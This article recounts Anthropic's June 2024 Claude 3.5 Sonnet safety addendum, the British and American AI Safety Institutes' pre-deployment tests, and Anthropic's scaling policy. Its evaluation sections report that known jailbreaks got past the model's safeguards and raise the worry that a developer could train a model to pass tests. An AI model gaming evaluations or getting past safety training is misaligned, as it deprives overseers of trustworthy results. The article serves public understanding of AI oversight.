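# Anthropic's June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum and the start of government pre-deployment testing

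## Promises of early government access, 2023 to spring 2024

On 20 June 2024 the American company Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model. In a short safety addendum, the company disclosed that Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) had tested a near-final version before release. The disclosure drew notice because two months earlier the news outlet Politico had reported that Anthropic and two other leading developers had not given the institute access to unreleased models, despite pledges in 2023 to do so.

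Google DeepMind had already let UK AISI examine a version of its Gemini model before release, so the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not the first government test of an unreleased model. What Anthropic had promised in 2023 is less clear than the headlines of spring 2024 suggested.

### Model cards, early testing and Anthropic's safety levels

The June 2024 addendum extended a model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model can do, where it fails and how the company tested it for safety. Developers choose what goes into these cards, and in mid-2024 no British or American law required them to publish one.

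Pre-deployment testing is testing by the developer or an outside body before the public can use a model. A developer that learns of a dangerous ability at this stage can retrain the model, add safeguards or hold it back, whereas after release it has to fix a model that people are already using.

Emran Mian, a senior official in the British technology department, gave MPs one reason for governments to test models that companies already test themselves. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports that he thought it good that companies tested, but worried about their commercial interest in launching quickly and about companies "marking their own homework". Another reason is that governments know things the companies do not. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, makes this point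 about national security information. Someone judging whether a model would help to build a weapon needs to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret.

Anthropic had its own rules for such tests in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023 and still in force in mid-2024. The policy ties a model's safeguards to the dangerous abilities that testers find in it. It classifies models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous ability. For instance, it may give some information about making a biological weapon, but nothing reliable enough to be useful or better than what a search engine finds. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows a low-level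 ability to act on its own.

Under the policy, Anthropic had to test for ASL-3 abilities each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. If a model reached the ASL-3 threshold, the company could not release it without stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic classified the Claude 3 models of March 2024, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as ASL-2. It made both classifications itself, so an outside tester could be useful.

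### From "early or priority access" to Bletchley Park

The British request for access began with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). He announced the result on 12 June, saying the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). Because of the "or", priority access to a model already on sale would arguably satisfy the commitment. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody had made clear what the companies would share. In the run-up to that autumn's summit, officials were still negotiating how far they could examine the models, according to Information Age's *UK government calls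 for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, which relayed a Financial Times report.

That summit, the first international summit on AI safety, took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with the leading developers. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the closest thing to a published text of what they agreed. It lists ten company names, including Anthropic's. British officials usually spoke of nine companies, presumably counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

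The statement is cautiously worded and does not commit any company to give an unreleased model to UK AISI or anyone else. Participants "acknowledged" the need to assess the risks of new models both before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. They planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be deployed. Most of the leading developers were American, so the phrase about models developed within a country applied to the US government at least as much as to the UK government. However, the statement also preserved each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory.

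Ministers described the outcome in much bolder terms. In the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test models before and after release. UKTN could not establish whether the agreement was voluntary or binding (*Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak*, 2023). In December, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow pre-deployment testing (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). She said the government was not legislating because a law takes about a year to pass in Britain and the next models were due within six months.

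The summit also produced UK AISI, which Sunak created by making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The taskforce was a £100 million government team led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI), within the Commerce Department, the same month. Both institutes have since changed their names.

Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, published on 5 February, counted 23 technical researchers at the British institute and hoped for 50 to 60 people by the end of the year. Their tests were to cover four areas:

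- misuse, above all help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks
- effects on individuals and society
- the ability of AI systems to act with little supervision, including copying themselves and deceiving people
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build in

AISI had no power over a release and did not want to appear to have any. It would not declare a system safe, and the developer remained responsible for the decision to launch. It later said that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

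Hogarth also announced in February that pre-deployment testing had begun on "models from leading AI companies". Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, again citing the Financial Times, reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a flaw. China Daily, drawing on the same reporting, added that they were not legally required to change or delay a product because of the results.

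### The memorandum of 1 April 2024

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes on 1 April 2024. The published summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is a list of intentions. The institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods and infrastructure, and to carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They also planned to do technical research together and look into exchanging staff.

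They intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and contracts. The memorandum therefore did not override confidentiality agreements with developers. If a developer gave UK AISI an unreleased model under such an agreement, the American institute would see the results only if the developer's terms allowed it.

The summary does not explain how either institute would get an unreleased model. The only joint exercise it promises is on a model that anybody could already use. It also sets no timetable and does not settle which institute should go first when an American company is about to launch a product in both countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* commits the two governments to sharing "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of models, but is no more specific about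 access. The partnership gave the institutes a way to share information, but whether that would include anything about unreleased models still depended on the companies.

### Politico's report and the argument over voluntary testing

On 17 April Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan in the chamber whether UK AISI had gained access to the models that developers were about to release. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models both before and after deployment, but she would not name them, calling that "highly commercially sensitive information". Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) reproduces the exchange.

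Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, on Gemini, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to unreleased models, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary of the article. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, also summarized the story and said that Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without giving the institute any time to test it first. The newsletter called Claude 3 the most powerful language model then publicly available. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta objected to answering to multiple jurisdictions, and its spokesperson argued that, as an American company, it should only have to comply with American regulations. People at other labs mentioned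 the risk of leaking trade secrets and the delay that testing could cause.

These reasons are not equally good. The Bletchley statement gives some support to Meta's, because it refers to models developed within each government's own country, but the American institute was only months old and could hardly have replaced the British one that spring. Practical difficulties partly explain Jack Clark's remark, though it is easy to read as an excuse. Claude 3 came out a month after Hogarth had counted 23 technical researchers, and the companies had only recently asked how long a test would take and what its consequences would be. Google DeepMind, however, gave the same young institute some access.

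The Center for AI Safety treated the episode as a strong sign that voluntary commitments fail when they conflict with business interests. Readers commenting on the newsletter doubted that the three companies had made a commitment, and one suspected that the "agreement" was only the vague statement from the Bletchley session. Another concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but had not breached anything in writing. The newsletter then revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

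The published texts support the more careful reading. They don't clear the companies, though, because the remarks the newsletter quoted from Anthropic and Meta did not dispute that an agreement existed. Anthropic and OpenAI were also in a weaker position than Meta because they had been part of Sunak's June 2023 announcement as well as the Bletchley session. UK AISI's own descriptions varied too. In February, Hogarth wrote that companies "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". In May, AISI's *Fourth progress report* used much looser wording, stating that they had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

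It also remains unclear how much testing the institute had done. Hogarth's "models from leading AI companies" suggests more than one developer, but Politico found only Google DeepMind. In a statement to MPs about the Seoul summit in May, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, the government referred to the institute's "first pre-deployment testing". Outsiders could not resolve the discrepancy because ministers refused to name the models.

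The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, argued in *Safety first?* (2024), published on 17 May, that voluntary testing would fall short even where companies cooperated. Testers could usually do no more than send prompts to a model and read its answers. They could not inspect the training data, which made it hard to know what unexpected abilities to look for. The version they tested might also differ from the one released to the public, and small changes can override safety features. Above all, UK AISI could not stop a launch or attach conditions to it. The paper contrasted this with medicines, where a regulator can refuse approval, and called for laws giving UK AISI and other regulators a right of access and the power to block releases.

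The comparison with medicines is only partly convincing. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a drug and for what, but the Ada Lovelace Institute argues in the same essay that laboratory tests of a general-purpose model reveal little about the safety of the products other companies will build on it. If so, a power to block releases based on such tests would rest on weak evidence. The case for a legal right of access is stronger, because it does not require the tests to be conclusive, and the events of that spring had shown what happened without such a right.

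Governments and companies met again at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where sixteen developers agreed to eight commitments on identifying, assessing and managing severe risks, and on being open with outsiders about how they did so. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing. They promised only to disclose this, so a company could comply by reporting that no government had tested its model. Unlike the Bletchley statement, however, the commitment gave outsiders something they could check in a model card.

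The Commons science committee published its report on 28 May, during the campaign for the 4 July general election. It called the reported lack of access a major concern "if accurate", and asked the next government to confirm which models UK AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. If companies had refused access, the committee wanted the government to name them and set out their reasons for refusing.

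## The June 2024 addendum, its safety rating and the British test

Three weeks after the Commons science committee asked which unreleased models UK AISI had tested, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The disclosure is two sentences long and appears in the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, an eight-page document published with the model. Most of the addendum reports benchmark results, and its safety section fits on one page.

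Anthropic wrote an addendum instead of a new model card because it regarded the June model (the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it upgraded that October) as an evolution of the Claude 3 family. In its launch announcement, however, it presented the model as the first of a new Claude 3.5 family and described a "leap in intelligence". Both descriptions can be true, but treating the model as an evolution meant less documentation. In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) had promised model cards for "significant new models" without defining "significant". For training data, intended uses and security, readers had to consult the Claude 3 card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, and assume that it still applied.

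### Gains over Claude 3 Opus

The most striking gain was in coding. In Anthropic's test, the June model solved 64% of the problems, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, until then the company's most capable model. For each problem, Anthropic gave the model an open-source codebase and a plain-language description of a change, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The model could search and edit the files, run the code and correct its mistakes, but it had no internet access and could not see the tests used to score its work. A typical task required changes to three or four files, and some required changes to as many as twenty. A solution counted only if the finished code passed every test.

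On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 50.4% to 59.4%. Specialists agreed on the answers to these questions, but experts from other fields got them wrong even after half an hour with the internet. According to Anthropic's Claude 3 model card, specialists score between 60% and 80%, so the June model was just short of that range.

It also refused fewer harmless requests, with wrongful refusals falling from 8.3% to 1.7% on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch them. Correct refusals rose too, from 92.0% to 96.4% of the toxic prompts in a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the model was not simply refusing less of everything. These scores are now out of date, as by late 2026 leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

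### The fourfold trigger

The RSP required a full round of risk tests when effective compute had grown at least fourfold. For example, if a company trains a new model with 1.5 times the computing power of the last one it tested, using methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown threefold (1.5 × 2) and the full tests are not required. With 2.5 times the computing power, the growth would be fivefold and the tests would be required.

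In practice, nobody can measure the gain from better methods that precisely, so Anthropic estimated effective compute from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. It also intended its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that narrowly passed one round should not have been able to become dangerous before the next.

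According to Anthropic, the June model did not reach the fourfold compute trigger, but the company gave no estimate of how close it came, so outsiders could not check this. The coding results raise a doubt about the trigger itself. Anthropic's risk test for autonomy was similar to the coding test on which the score had risen from 38% to 64%. A model could evidently improve a great deal at the kind of work Anthropic used to judge a dangerous ability without triggering the compulsory tests. The policy had a second trigger to catch such improvements, which required tests every three months to account for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools. However, Anthropic cited only the compute trigger in the addendum.

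Anthropic ran risk tests on the June model anyway. It argued that developers should test frontier models regularly before release, even when their own rules do not require it, because they still had much to learn about how to test and how often. It also argued that practice on this model would improve the methods for testing more capable ones. Finally, it cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit, which it read as calling for targeted tests before any major release.

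### How Anthropic arrived at ASL-2

The tests covered weapons, hacking and autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks. A month earlier, Anthropic had explained in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it wanted both because question sets are quick to run but may not reflect real-world risk well, while trials with people give better evidence but take much longer.

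For hacking, the company used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system to find a hidden piece of text. For autonomy, it tested whether the model could write professional-quality code. The 2023 policy had set a different autonomy test, under which a model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and gathering resources. Coding is a reasonable substitute, since a model that can't write working software is unlikely to manage those tasks, but it tests only part of what the policy described.

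Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" in each area before it ran the tests. It meant them to be cautious, so that a model would cross them before reaching ASL-3. Setting them in advance made it harder to relax the standard under pressure to launch a product, though Anthropic conceded in May that such thresholds might be somewhat crude or arbitrary.

If the June model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have convened a council of its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), the leaders of its evaluation work and outside experts. The council would have decided whether the model was close enough to danger to need more intensive tests or stronger protection. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have changed the model's rating or stopped the launch.

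Refusals complicated the scoring, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will do badly on a test of chemical-weapons knowledge even if it has that knowledge. Under the RSP, Anthropic rates the model's underlying ability, because someone who stole the model could remove its safety training. Anthropic thought removing it would almost certainly cost less than 1% of the original cost of training.

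The company dealt with the problem in two ways. First, it measured how often the model refused questions on each topic, and found that the model refused enough of the dangerous ones to be much less useful to someone with clearly harmful aims. Second, it used "internal research techniques", which it did not describe, to get answers that the model would normally withhold. From these it estimated the score of a helpful-only model, one trained to help but not to refuse. Anthropic admitted that the estimate could be too low, since safety training may also make a model answer worrying questions vaguely. Training and testing an actual helpful-only version would have reduced this uncertainty.

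The June model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus in the risk areas but did not exceed any threshold. Anthropic rated it ASL-2 and wrote that this meant the model "does not pose risk of catastrophic harm".

### How much a reader could check

That sentence follows from the test results only if the tests measured the right abilities, the thresholds were low enough, the testers drew out the model's full ability and the scores fell below the thresholds. Anthropic published neither the thresholds nor the scores, so a reader could not tell whether the model had fallen short of a threshold by a wide margin or by a single question. Readers also could not tell how many people had taken part in the trials with non-experts.

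Anyone with access to the released model could rerun the tests that used GPQA, XSTest and the chatbot conversations, because those datasets are public. They could also try to get dangerous answers from the model. The coding problems and all the tests used for the rating were internal to Anthropic.

The good reasons for keeping questions about biological weapons secret apply much less to a score and a pass mark. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to share evaluation results publicly "where possible", and only a month before the addendum it had published a separate report on its risk evaluations of Claude 3 Opus.

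The wording was also stronger than the tests could support. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of a generative model's abilities. In May 2024 it repeated that testers could not guarantee they had drawn out every relevant ability. Such tests can support the claim that Anthropic found no sign of ASL-3 abilities. The flat statement that the model posed no risk of catastrophe is stronger, and supporting it required at least the margins by which the model stayed under the thresholds.

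Some of Anthropic's later admissions are relevant here. On 15 October 2024 it adopted a second version of the RSP, reviewed how well it had followed the first, and listed four shortcomings on its policy page. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In the same round, it had replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy without amending the policy. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

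Anthropic did not name the models involved. After a round of tests in June, the next would have been due around September, so the late round was probably not the one in the addendum. But the change to the autonomy tasks looks much like the coding tests that Anthropic described in June, and the other two admissions could apply to any evaluation during the policy's first year.

The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic said it used the time to improve the tests. Weak elicitation matters more because it lowers a model's scores, making a lower rating more likely. If the safety margin in one area was also a rough guess, a score below that threshold was weaker evidence than the policy was meant to provide. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), written for a wider audience, mentioned that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance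 but left out the problem with the margin. The company judged that all four shortcomings posed minimal risk and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. That may well be correct, but Anthropic kept the fuller account in an internal report.

### The test by UK AISI

A second opinion from a government body could have made up for some of this, but none was published, and little is public about the British test. Anthropic gave UK AISI a near-final version of the June model, and the institute tested it and shared the results with US AISI under the memorandum of April 2024. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported for the news service MLex that UK AISI had confirmed the test and would publish part of the results at some point. Hersey understood that this was only the second model a developer had submitted, after one from Google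 DeepMind. That fits with UK AISI's remark in May that it had tested "a frontier model" before its deployment.

There appears to be no separate British report on the June model. The first government figures on it came out that November, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used it as a comparison in their joint report on the October model.

Neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have disclosed how long the June test lasted, which risks it covered or what it found. There is also no public information on whether Anthropic changed the model or its safeguards because of the results. It is unclear whether the American institute received the full results or a summary, and there is no sign that it tested the June model before the launch.

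The institute's general methods give a rough idea of what the test could have involved. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Adds manual elicitation, new ways of attacking safeguards and some work by experts | One to two weeks |
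| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials that compare people with and without AI help | Several weeks |

Testers move up a tier when the quicker tests produce something worrying or surprising. The institute called this system a pilot, so it may not have been in place in June. If the June test stayed at the light tier, it would have been weak support for Anthropic's rating, because UK AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, reports that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, but not how deeply it tested each one.

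The depth of access is the most disputed point. One commentator argued soon after the launch that UK AISI had probably received only shallow access, meaning it could send prompts to the model with its safety training in place and do little else. The commentator inferred this because Anthropic didn't mention deeper access, which it would have had good reason to do, and described its techniques for getting around refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. If the commentator was right, the institute could have missed dangerous abilities that users would find later, with more time and better techniques.

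Anthropic described the test more favourably but in no more detail, and it did not say what access it had given UK AISI. It called UK AISI a partner that had helped to "independently assess" the model, and in the launch announcement it presented the test as part of its work with outside experts to test and refine the model's safety mechanisms.

The inference is plausible, but the test would have had some value even with shallow access. UK AISI lists breaking through safeguards as one of its ordinary methods, and that April it had found that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety training) worked on the public models it tested. Its testers could probably have got many refused answers out of the June model without Anthropic's help. But that takes time, and testers have little of it before a launch. UK AISI also acknowledged that its elicitation was still far from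 showing the most a determined user could get out of a model.

The disclosure was still an advance. In May the institute, like ministers, had been unwilling to name the models, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. Anthropic could name its own model without breaching anyone's confidence, and doing so was consistent with what developers had promised in Seoul a month earlier.

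### METR and the model's autonomy

The addendum also credits METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, with an "initial exploration" of the June model's abilities at such tasks. Anthropic gave no results from it. METR published its own evaluation of the June model on 30 October 2024, eight days after Anthropic released the upgraded version.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) later compared the June model with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on METR's general set of autonomy tasks. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the June model and worse than both the October model and OpenAI's o1. METR found no significant evidence that DeepSeek-V3 had autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models.

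An openly available model had therefore matched the June model on these tasks within eight months. Under the RSP, that would not have been a reason for a lower rating, because Anthropic left other companies' models out of its baseline for measuring risk, to avoid a race to the bottom. METR's ranking can't show how far the June model was from ASL-3, since METR used its own tasks and not Anthropic's thresholds. The ranking does make it less likely that Anthropic had overlooked an exceptional ability to act alone. METR's autonomy tasks offer no comparable check on weapons and hacking.

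## The first joint American and British tests, August to December 2024

In June 2024 US AISI received British results on a model it had apparently not tested itself. On 29 August it signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set up a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed US AISI. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

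Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding. NIST did not define a "major" model, specify a minimum length for a test, or mention any duty on the companies to act on the findings. That week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with penalties for developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement with US AISI, writing that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill.

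In April, Jack Clark of Anthropic had called pre-deployment testing very difficult to implement. He now wrote that the work with US AISI would build on UK AISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earlier that year. This is the most direct evidence that the June test served as a precedent, but it is the company's own account, and Clark did not explain what the new work would take from the earlier test.

Some of it probably concerned the practical terms of access. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials had asked developers in 2023 for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dropped the request when the companies refused. Testers instead used the models on the companies' computers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because some researchers feared that a developer who could see the tests might train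 a model to pass them. In return, the testers agreed not to type in classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives expert advice on the first can probably do so on the second.

### How the institutes tested the October model

The first joint test under the new arrangements was of October's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and worked together on methods and interpreting the results. They had access for a limited period before the launch but did not say how long.

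Staff first did trial runs on a development set of practice tasks and read through the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They fixed the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set of tests. In a final review, they found and corrected a few more bugs. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published their report on 19 November.

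The trial runs and reviews matter because a faulty test makes a model look weaker than it is. In UK AISI's hacking tests, for instance, the model sometimes found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. Staff had to pick out those cases by hand and count them as correct.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, such as running a command or a short program. The software carried out the action in a sealed-off environment, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished the task or hit a limit, which was 100 messages in US AISI's hacking tests.

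The institutes ran some or all of the same tests on three public models: the June model and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, so comparing those two is fairer than comparing Claude with an OpenAI model, where a small lead for Claude means little.

US AISI also had a helpful-only version of the October model that Anthropic had not made public. This was deeper access than one commentator had assumed UK AISI got in June. US AISI described using this version only to grade answers in the safeguard tests, where an ordinary model might have refused to grade harmful material. Neither institute reported using it to measure dangerous abilities, although it would have removed the problem of refusals in those tests.

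### Results in four areas

For biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The benchmark's creators had also collected answers from experts with PhD-level training. The October model matched the experts at reading tables from scientific papers and slightly outperformed them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It did significantly worse at reading figures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and working through molecular cloning, in which researchers cut and join pieces of DNA.

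The model's result on the sequence questions depended on tools. US AISI let the model run Python code with standard biology packages because the experts could also use outside tools on those questions. Without the packages, the model scored significantly below the experts. Earlier tests of biological ability had often left out tools, and US AISI argued that including them was closer to how people use these models.

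These tests did not measure knowledge of biological weapons, which US AISI left to future work. The institute also thought that laboratory trials with people would be a better guide to real-world effects than multiple-choice questions. UK AISI withheld all its biology findings. The public therefore saw only the biology results from US AISI, whose budget TIME put at about a tenth of UK AISI's.

The hacking results were more detailed. UK AISI gave the model 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private so that the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Experts graded each task by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no security knowledge, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

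The main measure was Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. It suits tasks where users can easily check for success and retry after a failure, as an attacker often can. On this measure, the October model solved 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice tasks, while the June model solved 82% and 29%. Three higher-level tasks were not solved by any model.

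UK AISI also tried helping the model with some tasks it had failed. On one apprentice-level task, testers gave it the correct strategy and part of the code, but it still could not finish. On a harder task, it regularly found two of the target's three weaknesses but made no progress on the central one, even with hints. These trials are useful because a real attacker would work with the model rather than leave it to run on its own.

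US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. In ten attempts, the October model solved 13 of them (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). No model solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The gap between the two Claude models on the 14 apprentice tasks is just as small, since 36% means five tasks solved and 29% means four. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how far a score might move with a different choice of tasks. It equals the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes in 14, the standard deviation is about 0.48, and 0.48 ÷ √14 is about 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The 7-point difference is about half the standard error, so it is very weak evidence that the October model was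 better at hacking.

US AISI tested software and AI development with nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% usually means matching the best human result. The October model averaged 57%. The June model averaged 46% in the results table, although the institutes' summary lists 48% for the best comparison model. US AISI did not consider the October model's lead statistically significant. The June model did much better than the October model on one task, making a language model run faster.

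The October and June models scored almost the same on UK AISI's own software engineering tasks, at 66% and 64%. The October model did better on general reasoning tasks, such as researching a question or interpreting data. TIME later reported that the institutes had found it better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. It did have the highest scores, but neither lead over the June model was large enough to be strong evidence that it was better.

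Both institutes found that known methods of getting around the model's safety training worked for most harmful requests, as earlier research had found with other public models.

### Public figures for the June model

Because the institutes used the June model as a comparison, their report put government figures on it into public view five months after its release:

| Test | June model | October model |
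|---|---|---|
| UK hacking tasks, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 82% | 90% |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 29% | 36% |
| Cybench (average of single attempts) | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| MLAgentBench (average score) | 46% | 57% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 64% | 66% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 29% | 47% |

The institutes got these results by testing the version of the June model that Anthropic had already released, alongside the October model, so they are separate from the results of UK AISI's test in June. Readers can learn much more about the June model's risks from the institutes' results than from Anthropic's addendum, because the institutes published scores, the number of tasks and the margin of error. Solving most beginners' hacking tasks and four of 14 apprentice ones looks consistent with an ASL-2 rating. The figures can't confirm the rating, because the institutes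 did not use Anthropic's thresholds or measure how much the model would help someone who wanted to do harm.

### How much the results could support

The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as showing whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a narrow set of abilities on a version that might differ from the final one. Users with more time would probably find better ways to draw out its abilities and get past its safeguards. The tests had also cost far less than paying people to do the same tasks, so a larger budget might have produced higher scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, calls the findings "preliminary" for similar reasons.

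This caution is justified. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, similarly told TIME that testing was not yet good enough to rule out all risks with confidence. The limits on time and money also all tend to make the tests underestimate the model, so a high score in the report is firmer evidence than a low one. The finding on safeguards is among the most solid, since testers only had to find attacks that worked, not prove that none existed.

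The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew much stronger conclusions. It argued that the model combined dangerous biological abilities with weak safeguards, and that any other industry would recall an important product that failed key safety tests. It also worried that the institutes had so little time and money for their work, particularly as Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals. At a minimum, it wanted Congress to formally authorise US AISI and empower it to continue its work.

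The comparison with a recall goes too far, because the institutes had set no safety standard for the model to fail. The biological claim is based on one of the five question sets, and the model was clearly behind the experts on three of the others. The group's concern about safeguards is well founded, although the institutes noted that developers can also prevent misuse by means outside the model, and that they had not tested these. Its complaint about resources is stronger, because the institutes made the same point.

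### Anthropic's October addendum

In its *Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic reported that the October model had stronger abilities in all the risk areas the company tested, but none that required ASL-3 safeguards. As in June, it gave neither the thresholds nor the scores behind this judgement. It mentioned the two institutes' joint test but none of their findings, including that they had got past the model's safeguards. The addendum also reported that the model correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts from real conversations, down from 96.4% for the June model, though Anthropic's own testers found slightly lower overall rates of harmful answers than before.

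The joint report does not contradict Anthropic's rating, and the small differences it found between the two models make a sudden leap in dangerous ability less likely. The coding results are harder to reconcile. The score on Anthropic's internal coding test rose from 64% to 78%, while UK AISI, using different tasks, had found a rise of only two points. As in June, Anthropic reported that the model had not triggered the full evaluation protocol in the company's RSP, but it ran risk tests anyway.

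The October model could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It completed only 14.9% of tasks on a standard test, against about 72% for people, and Anthropic concluded that the new ability did not change the risks it needed to test for. The joint report contains no outside check of that conclusion, because none of the tools the institutes listed for their agents worked through screenshots.

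### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

That autumn, the institutes tested a second model, OpenAI's o1, before its release. OpenAI launched it on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their report 13 days later, on 18 December, compared with four weeks after launch for the first model. The procedure was largely the same. US AISI and UK AISI again had limited access and shared their findings with the developer before launch. They reused Cybench, LAB-Bench, MLAgentBench and the British hacking and software tasks, and UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

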